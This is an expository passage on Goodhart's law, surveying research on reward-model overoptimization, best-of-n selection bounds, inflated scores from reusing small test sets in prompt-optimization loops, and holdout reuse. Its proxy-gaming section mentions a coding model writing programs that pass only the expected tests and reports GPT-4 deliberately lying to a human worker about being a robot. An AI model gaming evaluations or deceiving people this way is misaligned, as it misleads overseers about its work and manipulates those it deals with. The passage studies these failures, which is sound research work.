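*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a proxy fails under pressure into four types. The example with normal errors belongs to the regressional type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Possible with a withheld objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection for the proxy also selects for error | Yes |
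| Extremal | The relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme scores | Yes |
| Causal | The optimiser raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | Not by selection alone |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own purposes | Much less likely |

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional and extremal types with a "regulator" that sets a threshold and accepts every state of the world whose metric exceeds it. The states do not respond to the metric. This matches an outer loop that filters the outputs of a generator that has no access to the score.

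Causal failures need an intervention. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. Telling the generator to write more may then add length without adding information. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), points out that this problem disappears if the optimiser only samples and picks. Best-of-n does only that, but a loop with a control interface also changes how the generator writes. If one of the interface's settings happens to control length, the loop can cause this failure even though the generator has no information about the score.

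Withholding the score from the generator mainly helps against adversarial failures, because an agent has to know or guess a metric to exploit it deliberately. Garrabrant suggests keeping proxies secret for this reason, but cautions that this probably won't work against a superintelligent adversary. Outputs can still score highly without being good through regressional and extremal failures, which don't require the generator to know the score.

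### Rare, very large errors

With normally distributed errors, the goal value keeps improving because very large errors are so rare. In the example, a score of 10 most likely comes from the goal and the error contributing about 5 each. An error of 10 with an ordinary goal value is far rarer.

A *heavy-tailed* distribution reverses this. The probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, so e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 outputs, whereas a goal value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so nearly every output that scores above 10 has an ordinary goal value and a large error.

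Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. Let V be the goal value and X an independent error, and accept only outputs with V + X above a threshold t. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as t rises

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The strictest selection is then no better for the goal than no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average goal value instead grows without bound as selection gets stricter. These results also require some regularity conditions on the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which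 it is harmful.

A small KL divergence does not prevent a large rise in the average score when the tails are heavy. In the same error distribution, raising the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases the average score by more than 10, but the divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some distribution has an average as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like. This is impossible for a light-tailed score, because a small divergence allows only a small change in the average.

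Kwa and colleagues tested whether real evaluators are heavy-tailed, using two *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which answers people prefer. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only 0.026. This is fairly good evidence of light tails in those two models, but not in evaluators written as programs, where dividing by a number close to zero can produce an enormous score.

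Materzok's board score lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, but this bound does not prevent other failures.

### A proxy that breaks down at the extremes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Reward |
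|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correlates strongly with acceptability among the generator's ordinary outputs (0.88), but C, the worst output, has the highest reward. Applying best-of-n to these figures gives the following averages.

| n | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
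| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, so reward and acceptability both rise. But C is selected whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 8% at n = 4 and 87% at n = 100. As n grows, reward keeps rising, but acceptability ends far below its starting value. A test on 30 ordinary outputs would probably miss the problem, since there is a 55% chance that none of them is C.

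This is an extremal failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant say can arise in two ways. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well only where its makers had data, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation between the proxy and the goal may change beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer track the damage in the same way.

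Limits on which outcomes are possible can also break the relation between a proxy and the goal. Garrabrant considers two correlated normal variables, one for the proxy and one for the goal, and discards every point outside a large circle around the origin. As the sample grows, picking the point with the highest proxy score at first improves both. Once the sample is large enough to include points near the edge of the circle, the boundary determines which point is picked, and the goal there is close to zero, even though the two variables are still correlated across typical points.

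Even light-tailed errors can stop the improvement if they depend on an output's goal value. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that is exactly right about outputs whose goal value is more than one standard deviation from the average, and makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so the average goal value of the selected outputs cannot rise above 1, however strict the threshold.

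The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding that a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, inevitably improves performance on the goal at first and then worsens it. That cannot hold for every evaluator, because performance on the goal never declines in the example with independent normal errors. A decline requires errors that matter more at high scores, as in the three-output example.

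The harm over-optimisation can do depends on which outputs are possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare acting at random with competently maximising an arbitrary reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world. They give conditions under which a capable agent does worse than random behaviour unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. In the same model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. By contrast, the worst output a search over 16-by-16 boards can return is a dull pattern.

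### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

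They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain over the unoptimised model followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it erodes. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates) with a gain of 1.25. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5.

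Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats. It then predicted new results well for up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, one of the four types, as optimisation moves the answers away from those on which the proxy was trained. Regressional error of the normal kind reduces the gain but cannot make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. The reward models they tested appear to be light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not cause a decline.

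Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one over-optimised about as much as the smaller one. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

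They also found that equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement and to reach the point of over-optimisation. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. The proxy score may therefore be the more practical measure for an outer loop, whose divergence is hard to define.

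### A generator that is blind to the reward

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, using a model that comes close to formally describing a withheld objective.

The model has a large stock of possible responses. The gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. A *reward-blind* base policy picks one of these without any information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy also has the results of M pairwise comparisons. Let K be the limit on its average KL divergence from the base policy, and Δ its gain in average gold reward over μ. Then

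Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is limited either by how far selection may move the outputs or by how much data there is about people's preferences.

The proof of the first limit, σ√(2K), takes three steps. Let R be the gold reward of the chosen response.

1. Under the reward-blind policy, the choice is independent of the rewards, so R behaves like a single draw from the normal distribution. For any t > 0, the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is therefore at most e^(t²σ²/2).
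2. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, a standard inequality gives E_P[f] ≤ D_KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f]. Take P as the informed policy, Q as the reward-blind one and f = t(R − μ). The result is tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
3. Divide by t to get Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For best-of-1,000 with a perfect evaluator, K is 5.91 and the bound is 3.44σ, close to the true average gain of 3.24σ.

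This proof does not involve the evaluator, so it also applies to the evaluator's errors. If those errors are normally distributed under the unselected generator, with standard deviation σ_E, selection can raise the average error by at most σ_E√(2K). A larger divergence K therefore allows both more improvement on the goal and more error.

The second limit comes from the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. On average, a fraction p of the covered responses are admissible, so the informed policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit. Raising K much beyond log(pM) therefore brings little gain.

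### Testing the new law

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 600 responses with a language model and used the gold model to compare them in 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

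The law predicts that this peak rises linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Returns diminish steeply under this law, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%.

√log M also fitted well in nine other settings, which varied the size of the proxy, added noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's comparisons, or replaced best-of-n with a smoother reweighting of the responses. Across all ten settings, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. The evidence against √M and M is strong, but log M without the square root did almost as well. It explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √log M when the comparisons were noisy. With noise-free comparisons, √log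 M fitted better for the two larger proxies.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound is an upper limit on improvement, so it levels off instead of falling and does not explain why too much optimisation makes outputs worse. In the theoretical construction, the proxy's score for each response is the expected gold reward given the data, so it never overstates the gold reward on average. In the example with equal normal errors, such a proxy's scores would be half the raw scores, which would keep the ranking the same and make the predicted gain correct. Proxies trained in practice are not guaranteed to avoid overstating the gold reward.

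Reward-blindness is also a stronger condition than withholding the score. A reward-blind policy has no information about the intended goal, whereas a real generator usually has a lot. A language model asked for a helpful answer has some ability to write one, even if it never sees the evaluator's score. The √(2K) part can still hold, provided σ is the spread of goal values among the generator's own outputs and those values are close to normally distributed. The data limit is less certain to hold, because the generator may already favour good responses that the comparisons do not cover.

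The gold rewards in the experiments were not exactly normal. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, all the distributions were skewed towards low scores, and one had noticeably heavy tails. The law still fitted well. If the rewards were truly heavy-tailed, the first step of the proof would fail, because the average of e^(t(R−μ)) would be infinite. The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement, and the experiments would not reveal faults in it.

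In the model, the pairs for comparison are also fixed in advance, without regard to the rewards. An outer loop instead uses each score to choose what to measure next, and it can call the evaluator again at any time. If the evaluator is a program, there may be no preference data at all, so no M to limit the search. Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection of preferences as an open question for their theory.

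## How reusing a small test set overstates progress

An evaluator can measure the right thing and still give misleading scores if it tests each candidate on too few examples. Suppose a loop is searching for the best instruction for a language model that sorts customer messages. The goal is accuracy over all possible customer messages, but the evaluator checks only a random sample of 16. An instruction with a true accuracy of 70% will average 70% over many such samples, but its score on a single sample has a standard error of about 11.5 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3/16) ≈ 0.115). A loop that keeps the highest scorer will therefore favour instructions that happened to suit those 16 messages.

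Using more messages reduces this error. With 256, the standard error is 2.9 points. But a larger sample does not correct a flawed evaluator. If the answer key puts all complaints about fees in the wrong category, adding messages only gives a more precise measure of agreement with the wrong key. In 2022, over-optimisation revealed flaws of this kind in reward models.

Materzok's evaluator scores the board itself instead of testing it on sample tasks, so its scores have no sampling error. Sampling error arises when an outer loop searches for prompts, programs or agent designs and tests each one on a limited set of examples.

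### The winner's curse with four candidates

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models a loop that improves an instruction over many rounds, called generations. In each generation, a language model writes K rewrites of the current instruction. The loop scores the rewrites and the current instruction on the same n selection items, and adopts the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction.

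Let Δ_k be the true gain in accuracy from rewrite k, and Δ̂_k the gain the loop measures. The model is

Δ̂_k = Δ_k + c + η_k.

All the rewrites in a generation share the error c, because the loop compares each of them with the current instruction on the same items. If the current instruction did unusually badly on those items, all the rewrites look better than they are. The individual error η_k comes from how well the items happen to suit rewrite k.

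The true gains are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the individual errors with mean zero and standard deviation e. Three more symbols are needed:

- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the measured gains within a generation.
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between rewrites.
- κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws. For K = 4 it is about 1.03.

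The shared error raises or lowers all the measured gains equally, so it does not affect which rewrite wins. Apart from that error, the measured gains are K draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the highest exceeds the mean by σκ on average. As in the earlier example with normal errors, only a fixed share of this lead is real, here h². The rest is individual error, so the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by an average of

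(1 − h²)σκ.

If the items are newly drawn, c averages zero and adds nothing to this figure, although it can distort any single comparison.

For an example with invented numbers, let K = 4, μ = −5 points and s = 6 points, so that most rewrites are harmful. The individual error shrinks with the square root of n, so if it is 8 points with 16 items, it is 2 points with 256.

| Selection items | σ | h² | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Overstatement |
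|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 0.36 | +5.30 | −1.29 | 6.59 |
| 256 | 6.32 | 0.90 | +1.51 | +0.86 | 0.65 |

With 16 items, the overstatement is 0.64 × 10 × 1.03 ≈ 6.6 points. The highest-scoring rewrite appears to improve accuracy by about 5 points but on average lowers it slightly. With 256 items, the measurement is more accurate, and the loop also picks better rewrites.

These averages describe the winner before the loop decides whether to adopt it. Adopting only rewrites with a positive measured gain increases the bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a single rewrite that is truly worse by exactly one standard error. It passes only when measurement error raises its score by more than one standard error, which happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors. If the standard error is 8 points, a rewrite that truly lowers the score by 8 points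 will appear to raise it by about 4 on average when the loop adopts it.

### Reusing the same items

Most systems keep the same selection set for the whole search, so an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score. Hu and Tang call the difference between an instruction's selection score and its accuracy on held-out items its *inflation*. An inflated score is hard to beat because a later rewrite must be either much better or lucky on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It would make the search accept fewer rewrites, and might make it reject real improvements.

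The formula assumes newly drawn items, so it should work best in the first generation. In that generation, scores on 16 items overstated the gains from adopted rewrites by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted after allowing for the adoption rule. Predictions for individual tasks were off by several points. When the loop replaced an instruction it had already selected on the same items, the overstatement was only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. This is consistent with lock-in but does not prove it.

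The inflation still accumulated. With 16 items it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20.

Drawing new items in every generation may not solve the problem. When Hu and Tang tried it on one task with 64 items, the loop adopted about twice as many rewrites and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This was an exploratory test with three runs per method, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. But the result makes sense if most rewrites are harmful, because each new sample gives them another chance to score well by chance.

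### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses in writing and ran a larger study. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 generations, with four rewrites in each. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang ran each method eight times on each of the four combinations of model and task they tested. They measured held-out accuracy on a separate set of 600 items that the search never used.

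The model that wrote the rewrites received four examples of its own mistakes, but these came from a different pool of items. It never received the selection scores, so in this respect the study resembles a search that withholds its objective from the model.

The table gives results for *greedy acceptance*, which adopts the best rewrite whenever its measured gain is positive. All figures are in points and are listed in order for 16, 64 and 256 selection items.

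| Model and task | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy | Real gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. The evidence that the larger set reduces this error is strong in three of the four settings and a little weaker on Banking77 (p = 0.058). There, loops with 16 items raised their selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so anyone who saw only the selection scores would have thought the search was working.

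The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but required 16 times as much evaluation. The larger set had no clear benefit on GSM8K.

These loops began with one-sentence instructions such as "Classify the question", which are easy to improve. Hu and Tang also ran the loop on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. When there is less room for improvement, more of the measured gain is likely to be luck.

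### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two established prompt optimisers. GEPA, described earlier, returns the prompt with the best score on its selection set. MIPROv2 has a language model write a fixed pool of instructions at the start, then uses Bayesian optimisation to search among them. The scores cannot influence the wording of any instruction, so MIPROv2 is the closest example here of a search with a withheld objective.

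Each figure is an average over five runs. The measured gain comes from the selection set and the real gain from the 600 held-out items.

| Optimiser and task | Measured, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Measured, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
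| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, only about half of GEPA's measured gain on TREC was real, and almost none of its measured gain on Banking77 was. This is no reason to doubt GEPA's published results, which come from separate test questions.

The size of the selection set made little difference to GEPA's real gains. Hu and Tang gave every run the same budget of 1,000 item evaluations, and scoring each candidate takes fewer of them when the selection set is small. With 16 items, GEPA could call its rewriting model about 40 times, compared with three to five times with 256. The extra search apparently made up for the less reliable selection. Searching for longer did not help much, though. In new runs of 2,250 evaluations on TREC with 16 items, the measured gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5.

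The MIPROv2 runs with 16 and 256 selection items used the same number of trials and, in nearly every case, the same proposed instructions, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from selection. On TREC, selecting on 256 items doubled the real gain, with an improvement in all five runs. On Banking77, the 16-item search returned instructions that were worse than the original, but five runs are too few to be sure that the larger set reduced the overstatement. In three of the ten 16-item runs, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original.

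Hu and Tang tested only instructions, on tasks with clear right answers. They did not examine coding or agent tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a 2026 evaluation that covers agents, found that GEPA made strong gains on an initial set of tasks but showed weak or negative transfer to new ones. A larger sample of the initial tasks would not necessarily fix that, because the new tasks may require different skills.

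### Stricter acceptance rules

If small samples make harmful changes look good, a loop could require stronger evidence before adopting any change. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules.

*McNemar's test* uses only the items where exactly one of the two instructions is right, and adopts the rewrite if its lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. A *Bayes gate* uses a pilot study to estimate each rewrite's true gain, and adopts a rewrite only if that estimate is positive. Without shared error, the estimate is positive only if the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². In the worked example, that threshold would be 8.9 points with 16 items and 0.6 points with 256.

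The Bayes gate did improve isolated decisions. In an exploratory test with 16 newly drawn items per decision, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it adopted only 8% of rewrites, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance.

This advantage disappeared over complete runs. With 16 reused items, the gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, and either difference could be due to chance. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. At the usual 5% level, a rewrite that loses on no items must win on at least five to be accepted. On a 16-item set that is a measured gain of 31 points, and few real improvements are that large. On TREC, the smaller model's eight runs adopted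 only two rewrites in total under this rule, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance.

Lock-in may partly explain this, because it already makes greedy acceptance more cautious when items are reused. Hu and Tang do not recommend these rules as a general remedy.

### An audit set removes the bias but not the noise

A simpler approach is to let the loop search as before but measure its progress on an audit set. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating the total gain in 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which includes bias and random variation.

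| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score, corrected using the loop's own estimate of h² | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit set of 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit set of 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit set of 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit scores only the original instruction and the current one, so it needs 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the search uses. Because these items did not affect which instruction survived, the estimates are right on average. But their typical error, about 6 points, is as large as the average real gain, so a single audit of this size often cannot show whether a run has improved anything. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

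The correction based on h² needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias. But it was off by as much as 8.5 points in individual settings, because it cannot detect the shared error that builds up on reused items.

Sometimes a search produces a shortlist instead of a single winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for this case. The experimenter freezes the shortlist and takes a separate pool of test items. SIREN splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to decide how much weight to give each candidate, and scores the weighted combination on the other half. It does this for ten random splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, it estimates how much each item influences both the weights and the scores, then reweights the items at random many times. The guarantees require a smooth weighting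 rule and a shortlist fixed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven language models and two search methods. Reporting the highest score on the shortlist overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's figures stayed within 0.2 points of it.

The comparison favours SIREN, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, a candidate that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. Part of the 1 to 3 points is therefore the winner's real advantage over the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure mixes estimation error with a difference in reporting rules. Another of their baselines picks one winner on half of the items and scores it on the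 other half, again over ten splits. The highest score on the full pool exceeded this baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of reusing items.

### Limiting the feedback from a test set

An audit set is no longer independent if its results guide further searching. If an experimenter sees a poor audit result, changes the search and audits again with the same items, those items now have some influence on the outcome. The study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*, because each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones.

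Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that reuse can make even a large test set misleading. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy on new data. They kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. Each chosen attribute had a tiny chance correlation with the holdout labels, and combining hundreds of them produced a large false effect.

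Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn about the holdout set. For each question, it compares the results on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy holdout results, it returns no more results.

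In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, though the accuracy it returned was off by up to about 4 points. In theory, the number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. It still can't make a very small set reliable, because halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many items.

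Limiting feedback also seems to prevent overfitting by AI agents. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. When the agents received only a series of yes-or-no responses about their validation results, their improvements were real. Giving the same agents access to the validation data could make them overfit.

This protection has limits. Competition leaderboards can use *The Ladder* (2015), a method that responds mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that this method can overfit severely when the sample is small. Feedback on several criteria at once is also riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the harm from reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, and simple attacks on four language-model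 benchmarks produced false winners.

An ordinary outer loop lacks this protection because it receives the exact score of every candidate it tries. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which Bayesian optimisation substantially overfitted a model's settings to a validation set.

### Why Kaggle and ImageNet show less overfitting

Large, public test sets have shown less overfitting than these results might suggest. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, while a private part decides the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would make the private scores noticeably lower, but in most competitions the two scores were very close. Even among the top submissions, the effect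 of any overfitting was typically below one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with some large exceptions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If years of tuning had overfitted models to the old test images and caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

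The most important difference between the Kaggle competitions and Hu and Tang's loops is the number of test items. Among the accuracy-scored competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. Even if every submission had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the best public score would have been only about 0.4 percentage points too high. With four such candidates and 16 items, it would be about 13 points too high. Adaptive searching can inflate scores more than this, as the random-label experiment shows, but Kaggle's contestants evidently did little of it. The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found included competitions with very small test sets, one of which had only 90 public items. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items.

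A test set can also be reused more times when the candidates are similar. If two models get the same items wrong, an easy sample raises both scores equally and does not change which one is higher. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are similar enough for this to matter. In Hu and Tang's model, the luck of an easy sample is part of the shared error c. Their rewrites were less similar, and individual error made up about half of the noise in each comparison.

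Finally, contestants and vision researchers had many real improvements to find, whereas in Hu and Tang's runs only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were better than the instruction they would replace. Because there were few real improvements and only 16 items to identify them, luck had much more influence on which rewrite won.

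## How a search exploits a flawed evaluator that the generator knows nothing about

A high score that comes from a flaw in the evaluator persists when the loop adds test items, unlike a lucky result on a small test set.

*Proxy gaming* means scoring well through such a flaw instead of by meeting the intended goal. It can happen in two ways. In gaming by intent, the generator has some idea of how its output will be graded and writes it to score well. For example, a coding model might work out which tests will run and write a program that passes only those. In gaming by selection, the generator writes its outputs for other reasons, but a few happen to trigger the flaw, and the outer loop keeps those because they score highest.

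A search can exploit a flaw in the evaluator as long as the generator sometimes produces an output that triggers the flaw, even by accident, and the evaluator scores that output above the ones that don't.

We can't tell from a high score which kind of gaming produced it, because both can produce the same output. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a model's written reasoning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should hide this and make up an excuse, and then claimed to have poor eyesight. The reasoning connects the lie to its expected effect on the worker.

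Language models make it hard to test whether exploiting an evaluator requires knowledge of it, because a model that never sees its score may still infer from the task description how its work will be graded. Random mutation avoids this problem because it involves no inference.

### Creatures and programs made by random mutation

Digital evolution copies candidates, changes the copies at random and keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*. Random mutation is the generator, the fitness function is the evaluator, and selection is the outer loop. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

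In one anecdote, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall, rigid towers whose centre of gravity was high without any movement.

Krcah then switched to measuring how far the block that started closest to the ground moved away from it. A motionless tower gains nothing under this rule, but some very tall creatures still improved their scores almost tenfold. Their bodies were a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump. The new fitness function had removed one flaw and introduced another, and random changes to the creatures were enough to find both.

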